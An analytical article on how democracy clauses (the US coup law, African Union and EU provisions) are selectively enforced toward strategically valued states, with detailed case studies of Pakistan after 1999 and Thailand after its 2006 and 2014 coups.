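# Selective enforcement of democracy clauses toward strategically valued states

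## What democracy clauses require and how enforcement can be selective

A democracy clause is a rule in a treaty, charter or law that makes membership, aid or trade benefits depend on whether a state is democratic or has had a coup. The African Union and the Organization of American States suspend members under such clauses. The United States cuts aid under one, and the European Union writes one into most of its broad agreements with other countries.

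Governments enforce democracy clauses, and they have other interests in the states they are supposed to punish. Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some violators but not to others whose violations are similar in the respects covered by the rule. Critics usually suspect that the exceptions go to strategically valued states, meaning states whose bases, territory, money, resources or diplomatic support the enforcer wants to keep. The best-known disputed case is Egypt, where the army removed an elected president in 2013 and the United States did not end its aid. The issue also matters for some proposals to govern or share advanced artificial intelligence that would admit only democracies, because such a group would need its own democracy clause and someone willing to apply it.

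### Four kinds of clause

A state suspended from a regional body loses its seat and its vote. In June 2009 Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him out of the country. A week later the Organization of American States suspended Honduras under its Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001. Suspension mostly harms a state's standing, since trade and bilateral aid continue unless individual governments stop them.

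Some democracy clauses ban aid after a coup. The United States applied its ban to Mali after officers overthrew the president in 2020, and the ban was still in force five years later, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025).

The EU's essential elements clause is based on general treaty law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that violates a provision essential to a treaty's purpose commits a material breach, and the other side may then suspend the treaty. So the EU puts an article in its agreements stating that respect for democratic principles and human rights is an essential element. The Cotonou Agreement of 2000 with African, Caribbean and Pacific states had such an article and set out a procedure of consultations followed by "appropriate measures", with suspension as a last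 resort. After Fiji's coup of December 2006, the EU held consultations and then withheld some development money. Because the clause permits suspension but does not require it, the EU breaks no rule if it does nothing after a coup, even when that looks inconsistent with its response to the previous one.

Political conditions for membership put the most pressure on a state before it joins, when it still wants admission. Any European state that wants to join the EU must respect democracy and the rule of law, and the European Commission judges whether it does. In 1997 the Commission found that Slovakia, then under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar, failed the political conditions. The EU opened accession talks with other applicants but did not open them with Slovakia until after its government changed.

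### The US coup law

The American ban is the strictest of these rules on paper, because it requires a cut-off, while the EU clause only allows one. It is Section 7008 (formerly Section 508) of the annual act that funds the State Department and foreign aid, so Congress has to renew it each year. An earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023), traces the idea to the 1980s, when Congress worried about a possible coup in El Salvador. The United States was then paying for much of the Salvadoran army's war against left-wing guerrillas, so ending aid after a coup would have hurt the officers who depended on it. Because the law began with concern about a strategically valued state, it is hard to argue that Congress never meant the ban to apply to useful partners.

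The ban applies only if the military overthrew the government or played a decisive role in its overthrow, and the ousted leader was "duly elected". The decisive-role wording was added later and covers coups in which soldiers act alongside civilians. The statute does not define "duly elected", so whether the ban applies can depend on how officials interpret the term. When Niger's army ousted President Mamadou Tandja in 2010, the State Department reasoned that he no longer counted as duly elected because he had stayed on past the lawful end of his term. On that reading, a leader can win a clean election and still lose that status through his conduct in office. The ban also does not cover a junta that topples a king, because the king was not elected, or a president who scraps term limits, because no one is deposed.

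The ban also covers less money than its wording first suggests. It applies only to aid to the government, and only under the parts of the act that fund bilateral economic aid, international security aid, multilateral aid, and export and investment support. A charity running clinics in the same country can still receive aid. The section itself exempts help for elections, public participation and a democratic transition. Congress also often adds notwithstanding language, which lets officials spend money despite other legal restrictions, including the coup law. The Congressional Research Service lists humanitarian and some health aid, counterterrorism, counternarcotics and police support, debt restructuring, education and the environment among the purposes covered by such language. The language also covers an entire account for Europe, Eurasia and Central Asia, and some or all aid for certain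 named countries, which have included Egypt, Pakistan, Burma, Sudan and Syria. The president can also release aid by determining that national security requires it and notifying Congress.

The aid still subject to a cutoff is mostly military. State Department funding for weapons and training stops. The section does not mention the Pentagon's own budget, but the Pentagon's main programme for training and equipping foreign forces generally stops too, because its statute forbids assistance that any other law prohibits. A coup determination, the formal US finding that the coup law applies to an event, therefore cuts support to the armed forces that carried out the coup. It also affects whatever the United States was using those forces for, which is why the finding is much harder to reach for a counterterrorism partner than for a country where Washington runs a few exchange courses.

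The secretary of state does not have to reach that finding by a given date or in a given form. Officials can study an event indefinitely, and aid continues in the meantime unless they choose to stop it.

The ban is hard to lift. Aid to the government can resume in full only once the secretary reports to Congress that a democratically elected government has taken office. Fiji waited from its 2006 coup until after its 2014 elections, and Sudan has been under the ban since 1989. This helps explain why American officials suspended aid to Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010 in line with the law but never formally invoked it. The Congressional Research Service notes that acting by policy left the executive branch free to restart some programmes when it chose. A government that wants to punish a coup and keep control of the timing therefore has a good reason to avoid a formal finding, even if it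 has no wish to protect the country concerned.

Congress changed that calculation somewhat in the act for fiscal year 2023 by adding a waiver. The secretary of state may now release aid to a country that fails the condition, programme by programme, after consulting other agencies and certifying to the appropriations committees that the national security interest calls for it. The stated purpose was to "improve consistency and transparency". Officials have less reason to avoid calling a coup a coup if a finding no longer ends every aid programme at once. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to give maritime security help to Gabon. After the 2023 findings on Niger and Gabon, the Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that the waiver had also made findings quicker, but two cases are too few to settle it. The waiver does at least produce a paper record, because officials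 who could once make an exception by staying silent must now sign a certification.

Recent funding bills have not changed the wording. The U.S. House passed a text for fiscal year 2026 that repeated both the ban and the waiver. The act that became law on 3 February 2026 keeps the ban and the report required before any aid resumes, according to the ONE Campaign's *ONE NSRP FY26 Congressional Requirements* (2026), an advocacy group's list of the duties in the act. For fiscal year 2027, the House bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8595* (2026), repeats both paragraphs unchanged. The House passed that year's State Department bill in July, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version on 16 November. Congress has also cleared a stopgap that extends funding to 11 December 2026, according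 to Marcia Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Stopgaps normally carry forward the previous year's conditions, so the 2026 terms still apply.

### The African Union rule

The African Union uses the phrase "unconstitutional change of government" for coups and similar seizures of power. African heads of state set out the policy in the Lomé Declaration of 2000, and the Union's founding treaty bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from taking part in the Union's activities. The fullest statement of the policy is in the *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which member states adopted in 2007 and which came into force in 2012. According to the legal study *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance: Past, Present and Future*, officials at the Union's Commission had planned another declaration but then persuaded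 member governments to authorise a binding treaty. They argued that a treaty would gather scattered commitments in one text and that the Union had already adopted plenty of declarations.

Article 23 of the charter, in the text given in the African Court's *Article 23*, lists five illegal means of taking or keeping power:

- a coup against a democratically elected government;
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government;
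- its replacement by armed dissidents or rebels;
- an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election;
- a change to the constitution or the laws that infringes the principles of democratic change of government.

A sitting government can do the last two without involving the military. On paper, the Union can treat a president who rewrites the constitution to stay in office much as it treats a colonel who seizes power. The US law does not cover that president. In practice, the Union's suspensions have nearly always followed military takeovers. Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 is an exception, because the incumbent lost an election and refused to leave. Countries whose presidents rewrote term limits have kept their seats. This uneven enforcement favours incumbents in general, including those of no strategic interest to anyone. Incumbents applying the rule to themselves would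 produce the same pattern even if geopolitics played no part.

Under Article 25, the Union's Peace and Security Council suspends the state. The suspended state must still meet its obligations to the Union, above all on human rights, and the Union keeps up diplomatic contact and works for a return to democracy. The perpetrators may face trial before the Union's competent court. The Assembly of heads of state may add other sanctions, and it must punish any member that instigated or supported an unconstitutional change in another state.

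Paragraph 4, the most demanding part, bars the perpetrators from standing in the elections that restore democratic order and from holding any position of responsibility in their state's political institutions. Without it, a general could seize power, organise a vote while controlling the army and the state broadcaster, and return to the Union as an elected president.

US law has no such bar. The secretary of state has to report to Congress that a democratically elected government is in place, but the coup leader may head it. The same election can therefore satisfy the American rule and break the African one. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who took power in Gabon in 2023, won the presidency in April 2025, and Washington lifted its ban. The African Union lifted its suspension too, and did the same for Guinea after the coup leader Mamadi Doumbouya won the election of December 2025. The news site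 allAfrica's *African Elections* compares both African Union decisions with article 25 and says such elections arguably legitimise a power grab. Washington's decision on Gabon is at least consistent with US law, but it is hard to read either of the Union's decisions as anything except a failure to apply its own charter.

### How a clause goes unenforced

An enforcer that wants to spare a violator can do so in several ways, some of which leave outsiders more evidence to check than others.

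The simplest way to avoid enforcing a democracy clause is to make no finding. The State Department never determined whether the events of 2013 in Egypt were a coup. American officials also did not comment publicly on whether Algeria had one in 2019, when the army's chief of staff called for the president's impeachment and the president resigned. The law sets no deadline, so the government can stay silent indefinitely, which leaves critics no official reasoning to challenge.

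Officials can also relabel the event as something the rule does not cover. The State Department called the removal of Zelaya in Honduras a "coup d'état" but said it was not a "military coup", citing the legislature and courts that had endorsed the army's actions. Congress later removed the word "military" from the section's title. In Burkina Faso in 2014, where commanders pressed the president to step down during large protests, US officials spoke of a "popular uprising". Anyone can at least compare such labels with what happened.

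A waiver or a special law releases the benefit openly. Examples include the 2024 waiver for Gabon and the notwithstanding language that Congress has written for Egypt in funding acts since fiscal year 2014. Such laws do not always favour the government in power, because that depends on what the money pays for. Congress also passed notwithstanding language for certain aid to Burma after the 2021 coup, and the United States has put sanctions on that junta.

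An enforcer can also impose a token penalty, announcing a suspension that barely affects the target because the programmes it stops are small or because officials have redesigned the larger ones to fall outside the ban. The Congressional Research Service notes that many US programmes can comply by going through nongovernmental groups or changing in scope. There are good reasons to allow this, since few people want a coup to close a vaccination campaign, but it means that a simple count of suspensions will overstate how much punishment took place.

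The enforcer can also readmit the state before it has met the rule's conditions, as the African Union did with Gabon if article 25(4) is read literally.

### Telling selectivity from other reasons

Any of these outcomes can have an innocent explanation, so a list of coups that went unpunished proves little. A fair test compares cases that match on the criteria in the rule. For the US coup law, those criteria are that the leader was elected and that the army removed him or played the decisive part in removing him, not the country's size, its oil or the junta's conduct. If two such cases were treated differently, the next step is to ask whether strategic value explains the difference better than the legal wording, mass protest or the chance that punishment would have worked.

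The wording of the law explains more cases than critics tend to acknowledge. When the army pushed out Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017, the State Department did not call it a coup. But the Department had already said that Mugabe's re-election in 2013 "did not represent the will of the Zimbabwean people", and other legislation already prohibited the aid that a coup finding would have stopped. There was no such aid to protect, so the case offers almost no evidence about favouritism. Continued American aid to a monarchy that has never held a national election for its leader may be hypocritical, but it is not selective enforcement in the sense used here, because the coup law does not cover it.

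A legal reason is more believable if the enforcer applies it consistently. Tandja of Niger extended his existing term through a referendum, and the United States no longer considered him duly elected, so it did not apply its ban on aid after coups against duly elected leaders. Alpha Condé of Guinea changed the constitution in 2020 to run for a third term, yet the United States still applied the ban when soldiers removed him in 2021. Condé had at least faced voters in a new presidential election, which is a defensible but thin reason for treating the two cases differently.

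Neither Section 7008 nor article 23 makes an exception for popular coups. Mass protests may still influence officials who believe that protesters, rather than the military, brought the government down. One test is whether other takeovers that followed mass protests were treated as leniently. Mali had months of mass demonstrations against its president before the 2020 coup, and the United States applied the ban there. The American response was milder after Burkina Faso's demonstrations in 2014, but its president resigned under pressure, while Mali's resigned after mutinous soldiers had arrested him.

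The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the enforcer doubted sanctions would work. It may hold back because the target could replace the lost aid from another patron, or because a suspension would end its influence over the transition. Other patrons tend to want states with valuable bases or resources too, so high value and low leverage often occur together, and comparing two cases may not separate their effects. Officials' statements and writings from the time can help, particularly if they show concern about access to an airfield rather than about whether sanctions would work.

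Evidence of a state's strategic value, such as a base agreement, a transit route or a large arms contract, has to predate the coup. Otherwise, a state could be classed as valuable simply because it escaped punishment. Whether a government formally labels an event a coup also has to be scored separately from whether it suspends aid. For example, Honduras hosted an American military task force at Soto Cano air base when its army expelled the president. The State Department avoided the wording that would have triggered the coup law, as the strategic explanation predicts, but it still suspended aid, which does not fit that explanation.

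## Pakistan: coup sanctions imposed in 1999 and waived after September 2001

Pakistan allows a comparison within one country, whereas two countries always differ in ways other than strategic value. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew an elected prime minister in October 1999 and was still in power in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help for a war in neighbouring Afghanistan. American policy on the coup changed within weeks, although the ruler, the coup and the wording of the coup law stayed the same.

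### A cut-off with little left to cut

On 12 October 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Musharraf, who was visiting Sri Lanka. A few hours later the army put Sharif under house arrest, and Musharraf soon suspended the constitution and named himself chief executive. The coup law plainly covered these events. LePoer (2001), in *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*, a briefing for Congress, noted that international observers had judged Sharif's 1997 election generally free and fair, and the army had acted alone. Three days after the coup the State Department announced that it was applying the law, then numbered Section 508.

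The coup sanctions cost Pakistan very little. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999), American aid for the year came to less than $5 million. About $2.5 million of that went to counternarcotics work, which continued, and $1.7 million to a nongovernmental health programme, which stopped. "You cannot not provide what you are already not providing," the spokesman told reporters. Washington had ended most aid in 1990, when President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and had added further sanctions after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. *US cuts Pak aid, IMF funds uncertain*, a Reuters report (Storey, 1999), called the new cut-off "essentially symbolic".

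The coup did leave Pakistan with less sanctions relief than India, which had tested nuclear weapons in the same month of 1998 as Pakistan. On 27 October 1999 President Bill Clinton eased the nuclear sanctions on both countries. According to Rennack's *India and Pakistan* (2003), India regained export credits, investment insurance and training for its officers, while Pakistan regained only farm credits and commercial bank lending. LePoer attributes the difference to the coup.

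Von Soest and Wahman (2013), in *Are All Dictators Equal?*, a regression study that includes a case study of Pakistan, found the United States more hesitant in 1999 than European governments or the Commonwealth. They attributed this partly to old military and intelligence ties and partly to Musharraf's popularity at home. The period before September 2001 is therefore not a clear example of how Washington treats a country without strategic value to it. American officials applied the law promptly, but they had almost nothing to lose by doing so at the time.

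### The waiver law

On 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Musharraf offered President George W. Bush Pakistan's "unstinted cooperation". Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on 22 September. Two days later the two governments rescheduled $379 million of Pakistani debt, which cleared the arrears that had separately blocked aid.

The coup law still applied, and in those years it had no general waiver. Bush first bypassed it with an emergency power in the main foreign aid statute, paying Pakistan $50 million on 28 September and again on 16 October. Congress meanwhile passed a law specific to Pakistan, which Bush signed on 27 October. Wagner (2001), in *Bush Authorized to Lift Sanctions on Pakistan*, described the law as a reward for cooperating against terrorism.

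The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 107-57* (2001) set different terms for different fiscal years. For fiscal year 2002 and earlier, the ban on aid after a coup "shall not apply with respect to Pakistan". The president had to consult the relevant committees five days before committing money, but he did not have to make any finding about democracy. For fiscal year 2003, he could waive the ban only if he certified that doing so would "facilitate the transition to democratic rule in Pakistan" and was important to American efforts against international terrorism. The law also removed bars on aid connected with unpaid loans and shortened the notice Congress would get of some weapons transfers.

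Bush first certified both points on 14 March 2003, in the Federal Register's *Waiver of Coup-Related Sanctions for Pakistan* (2003). *Democracy related sanctions waived*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, noted that Pakistan then sat on the UN Security Council and had not said how it would vote on Iraq. The timing is probably less significant than it seems, because Congress had finished the 2003 aid act only in February and a waiver was due that spring anyway.

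Congress kept extending the authority, and Bush made the same two findings for fiscal years 2004, 2005 and 2007. Dawn's *US waives curbs on Pakistan* quotes his letter for 2004, and the 2005 findings are in the American Presidency Project's *Determination to Waive Military Coup-Related Provisions*.

### How much the aid grew

Epstein and Kronstadt (2011), in *Pakistan*, put total American aid to the country in fiscal year 2000 at about $37 million. The table below gives their figures for the following years in millions of dollars. The columns do not add up to the total because the table leaves out smaller security programmes.

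| Fiscal year | Total | Pentagon reimbursements | Grants for weapons | Economic aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 188 | 0 | 0 | 111 |
| 2002 | 2,057 | 1,169 | 75 | 711 |
| 2003 | 1,791 | 1,247 | 225 | 286 |
| 2004 | 1,135 | 705 | 75 | 317 |
| 2005 | 1,715 | 964 | 299 | 402 |
| 2006 | 1,813 | 862 | 297 | 553 |
| 2007 | 1,810 | 731 | 297 | 683 |
| 2008 | 2,127 | 1,019 | 298 | 591 |

The 2001 figure is a poor baseline because it seems to include $73 million for border security from an emergency act that Congress passed after the attacks but before the American fiscal year ended on 30 September. Aid grew about 56-fold from fiscal year 2000 to 2002.

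More than half of the money Pakistan received from 2002 to 2008, about $6.7 billion out of $12.4 billion, probably did not need a waiver. It was Pentagon reimbursement for Pakistan's support of American military operations. The United States does not officially class these payments as foreign assistance, and they came from a budget that the coup law does not directly cover.

The other columns better show what the waiver made possible. Grants for weapons rose from nothing to about $300 million a year. Economic aid included $200 million a year in cash for Pakistan's budget between 2005 and 2007, and Congress let Pakistan use its allocations for 2003 and 2004 to cancel about $1.5 billion of debt to the United States.

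### Europe and the Commonwealth

The EU could not invoke an essential elements clause in 1999 because its agreement with Pakistan dated from the 1980s, before the EU used such clauses. It called for a return to democratic rule and put off signing a new cooperation agreement that negotiators had finished in 1998. The EU set aside its objection to the coup and signed the agreement on 24 November 2001, almost a year before Pakistan held a national election. The new agreement contained an essential elements clause, which gave the EU a legal basis for suspending cooperation if another coup occurred.

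From January 2002 the EU also gave Pakistan duty-free access for textiles and other goods, under a scheme for countries fighting the drug trade. India challenged the scheme at the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body found in 2004 that the EU had no objective criteria for choosing the beneficiaries. The ruling concerned drugs and tariffs rather than democracy, but it shows how loosely the EU was choosing which countries to favour. The EU's cooperation agreement with Pakistan also came into force in 2004, although its own observers had reported serious flaws in Pakistan's 2002 election.

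The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, suspended Pakistan from its councils within a week of the coup and did not readmit it until May 2004, well after the United States had waived its sanctions. This difference fits the strategic explanation because the Commonwealth as a body was not fighting in Afghanistan. It does not prove that explanation, since Britain and other leading members were fighting there.

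### What the waivers certified

In April 2002 Musharraf held a referendum on extending his presidency by five years. He had no opponent and officially received about 98 per cent of the vote. Congress had required no finding about democracy for that year, so Bush did not have to reconcile the referendum with one.

Parliamentary elections followed in October 2002, after Musharraf had changed the constitution by decree to give himself the power to dismiss parliament. The elections produced a civilian prime minister, but the Congressional Research Service (2005) described the government as weak. An embassy official quoted by Dawn said that the March 2003 waiver already amounted to official recognition of the elected government. But the administration could have granted that recognition directly under the coup law by telling Congress that a democratically elected government had taken office, which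 would have ended the coup sanctions for good. It chose temporary waivers instead, which suggests that it did not want to defend that claim. It may also have wanted to keep some leverage over Musharraf.

The finding about democracy was also a weak test. Bush certified that a waiver "would facilitate" a transition to democracy. This was a prediction about the effect of aid, so slow progress under Musharraf could hardly disprove it. In December 2003 Musharraf promised to give up command of the army by the end of 2004. He kept the post, and Bush still renewed the waiver for 2005.

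On 3 November 2007 Musharraf, acting as army chief, suspended the constitution and dismissed the judges who refused a new oath. The state of emergency lasted six weeks. It did not trigger the coup law a second time, because no elected head of government was removed, but it was strong evidence against the prediction Bush had certified earlier that year. Kronstadt (2008), in *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*, records Bush saying on 20 November that Musharraf "hasn't crossed the line". Two days later the Commonwealth suspended Pakistan again.

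Opposition parties won the February 2008 election, and the Bush administration then made the finding it had avoided since 2002, which permanently ended the coup sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*. Musharraf resigned that August. Defenders of the waivers can point to this transition, but it followed a year of protests and court rulings against Musharraf, and Kronstadt reports signs that many Pakistanis saw American support for him as an obstacle to democracy.

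### Whether promised elections explain the relief

Pakistan's steps toward elections are a possible explanation for the 2001 law that does not depend on Afghanistan. In May 2000 Pakistan's Supreme Court gave Musharraf until October 2002 to carry out his reforms and ordered elections within 90 days of that date. He accepted the timetable, held local elections, and in August 2001 set the national vote for October 2002. In the House debate on the law (Congressional Record, *Authorizing President to Exercise Waivers of Foreign Assistance Restrictions*, 2001), the Republican Doug Bereuter argued that these steps would have justified a review of the sanctions even without the September 11 attacks.

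The dates make this hard to accept as the main reason. Musharraf had done or promised all of it before 11 September without getting relief from the coup law. When he made himself president in June 2001, the State Department said the coup sanctions had to stay until an elected government took office. Bush was already president by then, so the change of administration does not explain the later shift either.

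Some evidence supports Bereuter. Congress had already exempted aid for basic education, and in August 2001 Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage said there had to be "a way out for Pakistan". Washington might well have eased the coup sanctions around the time of the 2002 election. But it would have had little reason to ease them a year early, or to do so without requiring a finding about democracy while Pakistan had no elected national government.

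The second-year condition fits Bereuter's view better. Fiscal year 2003 began days before the scheduled election, so the need for a certification gave Musharraf a reason to hold the vote. He would have had a stronger reason if a flawed election had put the money at risk.

A single before-and-after comparison can also mislead if something else changed at the same time, so Pakistan's earlier history is useful. Washington had already tightened and relaxed a different rule during an earlier war in Afghanistan, in a sequence LePoer describes. In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter suspended military aid over a secret uranium enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and within weeks Carter offered Pakistan $400 million. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated a $3.2 billion package, and Congress allowed a six-year waiver of the nuclear restriction. The 1990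 cut-off came the year after the last Soviet troops left. Pakistan's nuclear programme had advanced by then, which partly explains the cut-off, but not why aid resumed in the early 1980s while the programme continued.

### The case for the waiver

Henry Hyde, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, based his case on military need rather than on Musharraf's promises. He told members that American aircraft were already over Afghanistan and that American forces depended on Pakistani facilities and intelligence. On this view, refusing a waiver risked losing that help in the middle of a war. Pakistan had been the Taliban's main backer, its officials feared unrest if the United States attacked Afghanistan, and its economy was in poor shape, so its government could reasonably expect something in return for the risk it was taking.

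Frank Pallone, a Democrat who opposed the bill, supported economic aid but saw no need to set aside the coup law because the president could already send military aid under his emergency power. But that power normally allows no more than $50 million for one country in a fiscal year, a small fraction of the $600 million the administration planned.

Musharraf promised to cooperate before he received any relief, though he surely expected some, and nobody can know how long he would have helped without it. Pakistan's help was valuable. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2008 that Pakistan had handed over roughly 500 wanted Al Qaeda fugitives. Hyde made a serious case for the waiver but conceded that the reason for it was Pakistan's strategic value.

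The waiver also allowed more than the argument justifies. Pallone and several other members worried that Pakistan would use American weapons against India. Epstein and Kronstadt later found that more than half of roughly $2.1 billion in weapons grants between 2002 and 2010 had paid for equipment of limited use against terrorists, including maritime patrol aircraft and anti-tank missiles. The Pentagon said these had significant anti-terrorism uses.

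## Thailand: an ally penalised after the coups of 2006 and 2014

Thailand has been an American treaty ally since 1954, yet American officials applied the coup law to it twice in eight years, within days of each coup. This does not fit neatly with Pakistan's experience, which suggests that the United States will set the law aside for a country it badly needs.

Thailand's strategic value to the United States was clear before either coup. *Thailand*, a briefing for Congress (Chanlett-Avery, 2008), lists Thai troop deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq, a joint operation in 2003 that caught a leading Southeast Asian terrorism suspect, and American use of the U-Tapao air base to support forces in the Middle East. In 2003 President George W. Bush also named Thailand a "major non-NATO ally", a status that brings easier access to weapons and credit.

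### The coup of 2006

Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra's party won the 2005 election outright, with strong support in the countryside. By early 2006 large crowds in Bangkok wanted him out of office, partly because his family had sold its telecommunications company and many suspected he had avoided tax on the sale. He called an early election for April, but the opposition boycotted it and the Constitutional Court annulled the result. On 19 September the army commander, General Sonthi Boonyaratglin, ousted Thaksin in a bloodless coup while he was governing as a caretaker before a new vote due in November.

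On 28 September the State Department announced it was suspending aid under the coup law. Fox News' *U.S. Suspends $24M in Military Help for Thailand* itemised the cuts: $16.3 million for counterterrorism training and equipment, $4.1 million in grants for weapons, $3.9 million for peacekeeping and $130,000 for other military training. Chanlett-Avery gives a higher total of more than $29 million. The counterterrorism money came from the Pentagon's budget, which the coup law does not mention. Counterterrorism was a high priority for Washington five years after the September 11 attacks, and a government looking only to protect its own priorities would have tried to keep that funding.

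Much American assistance continued, including police training, other counterterrorism work, health programmes and the Peace Corps. The American ambassador was reportedly the first foreign diplomat to meet the junta's prime minister. In May 2007 about 2,000 American troops joined Cobra Gold, held yearly in Thailand and then America's largest combined exercise in Asia. Many observers thought the American response to the coup was mild.

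The junta held an election on 23 December 2007, and its opponents won. The successor to Thaksin's banned party took 233 seats, eight short of a majority, against 165 for the party the military favoured. On 6 February 2008 Deputy Secretary of State John Negroponte certified that Thailand again had a democratically elected government, and the aid resumed. The certification was hard to dispute because the junta's opponents had won.

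### The coup of 2014

Thaksin's sister Yingluck Shinawatra was prime minister when protests began again in late 2013. According to *Thailand* (Chanlett-Avery, Dolven and Mackey, 2015), the crowds reached as many as 200,000 people, and their leaders wanted a "people's council" to replace parliament. Sporadic violence killed 28 people. The opposition boycotted an election in February 2014, the courts annulled it, and in early May the Constitutional Court removed Yingluck from office. On 22 May the army chief, General Prayut Chan-ocha, overthrew the acting prime minister who had replaced her.

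Secretary of State John Kerry said the same day that there was "no justification" for the coup. A day later Washington suspended $3.5 million in military aid, according to The Star's *US suspends $3.5 million in military aid to Thailand* (2014). By late June the suspended sum had passed $4.7 million. In *Testimony of Scot A. Marciel* (2014), Marciel told Congress on behalf of the State Department that the law required the suspension.

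The military snubs went further than in 2006. The US Navy cut short an exercise with Thailand, and Washington cancelled Hanuman Guardian, an army exercise. The Hill's *US scraps engagement with Thailand* reported that the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had called off a visit. The State Department also kept Thailand out of RIMPAC, a large naval exercise around Hawaii, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Military coup gets Thailand booted from RIMPAC lineup*.

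The Inquirer's *US cuts more aid to Thailand, considers moving military exercises* reported that in June 2014 American officials were considering moving a major regional exercise out of the country. Cobra Gold still took place in Thailand the following February, with 3,600 American troops, down from 4,300 the year before. Two months later American forces used U-Tapao for earthquake relief in Nepal, so the suspension had not ended their access to the base.

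Because the coup law bars assistance but not sales, Thailand could also still buy American weapons with its own money. At the time of the coup, it was upgrading its F-16 fighters and had agreed to become the first foreign buyer of the UH-72 Lakota, an American light helicopter.

| | 2006 coup | 2014 coup |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 September 2006 | 22 May 2014 |
| First suspension of aid | 28 September 2006 | 23 May 2014 |
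| Sum suspended | $24 million to $29 million | $4.7 million |
| Next Cobra Gold | May 2007 | February 2015 |
| End of the restrictions | 6 February 2008 | July 2019 |

After both coups, American officials had a possible legal excuse for not penalising Thailand, because neither ousted leader was plainly "duly elected". Thaksin was a caretaker in 2006, and a court had annulled his most recent election. The leader Prayut deposed in 2014 was an acting prime minister whom voters had never chosen for the post. The State Department did not try the kind of argument it used over Niger in 2010, though it could have. This is good evidence against the idea that Washington always looks for a way to spare its allies.

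### A formal penalty and a costly one

A penalty is formal when the enforcer invokes the rule and announces a sanction. Thailand received a formal penalty after each coup, but it is much less clear that either took away something Thailand would have changed its behaviour to keep.

The suspended $4.7 million was a little under half of the $10.5 million in American aid that Thailand received in a year, a figure that seems to leave out the Peace Corps. But it was worth less than an hour of trade between the two countries, which came to $47.4 billion in 2014, according to Chanlett-Avery and colleagues.

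Those comparisons slightly understate the loss, because the ban lasted five years and stopped new grants as well as existing ones. Thailand received about $2.7 million in weapons grants and military training in fiscal year 2013, which would have come to about $14 million over five years. But Thai forces recovered roughly that amount soon after the ban ended. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that Thailand was allocated $14 million in weapons grants for fiscal year 2021 alone.

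The suspension after the 2006 coup was the larger of the two. The United States suspended at least $24 million, at least three times the $7.8 million in aid it still gave Thailand in fiscal year 2007. But the suspension was brief, and the junta had an election planned anyway.

Officers may care about more than money, since losing invitations to exercises and places on courses can hurt their careers and their army's prestige. Before the 2014 coup Thailand and the United States held over 50 joint exercises a year, and more than 100 Thai officers trained in America in 2013. Still, there is little sign that the loss affected the junta's plans. In June 2014 it was talking about elections within roughly 15 months, but it later moved them to early 2016, then to August or September 2016, and then to November 2018. Thais voted in March 2019. A harsher penalty might not have hurried the generals either.

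Washington suspended the military aid it had, so the small sum was not itself a sign of favouritism. The exercises are better evidence, because the coup law did not decide what happened to them. Officials cancelled two exercises with Thailand but kept Cobra Gold, which had brought together forces from 27 countries and which Marciel called invaluable to the participating militaries. Cancelling it would have hurt the United States and its other partners as well as the junta. This is a reasonable ground for keeping an exercise, but it also means that the United States punished Thailand least where it would have shared the harm.

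### The European Union's response

The EU had no bilateral essential elements clause to invoke because it had negotiated a partnership and cooperation agreement with Thailand but had not signed it, much as with Pakistan in 1999. On 23 June 2014 the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, suspended official visits in both directions and said the EU would not sign the agreement "until a democratically elected government is in place". According to a longer extract of the conclusions in Isra News, a Thai outlet, member states had also begun reviewing their military cooperation.

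The ban on visits was narrow. Thailand's foreign ministry said it applied only to officials of ministerial rank and above (Khaosod English, 2014). The halt to trade talks mattered more. The two sides had opened negotiations on a free trade agreement in March 2013, and the Bangkok Post's *EU free trade talks put on fast track* reports that they stopped after the coup.

On 11 December 2017, more than a year before Thailand's election, the EU resumed political contacts with the country "at all levels". It cited a new constitution and Prayut's promise of a vote in November 2018, according to Business Recorder's *EU resumes official contacts with Thai junta* (2017). In the document announcing the decision, the Council of the EU still complained that the authorities were trying civilians in military courts. The election took place four months later than Prayut had promised.

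The EU did keep its other condition. VCCI's *EU Council to resume ties with Thailand* (2017), a notice from Vietnam's chamber of commerce, says that the trade talks and the partnership agreement still had to wait for an elected civilian government. In 2014 the EU had said explicitly that it would sign the agreement only with an elected government, but it had left itself free to decide when visits could resume. So it broke no explicit commitment by resuming visits in 2017, but in return for a promise it gave up the sanction that most visibly denied the generals recognition.

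The EU and Thailand signed the partnership agreement in December 2022 and reopened the trade talks in March 2023, while Prayut was prime minister. The agreement's joint committee met for the second time on 29 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU–Thailand talks signal progress on trade, security, and climate action* (2026). A tenth round of trade talks had begun the day before.

The EU's trade commissioner visited Bangkok on 27 November 2026, and Post Today (2026), a Thai news site, reported that negotiators had settled most of the trade agreement's text. They still have to agree on some policy questions and on market access for goods, services, investment and government purchasing. Both sides want to finish in 2026. The Nation's *Thailand–EU trade negotiations face key decisions on market access* (2026) also describes Thai concerns about farmers' rights and access to medicines.

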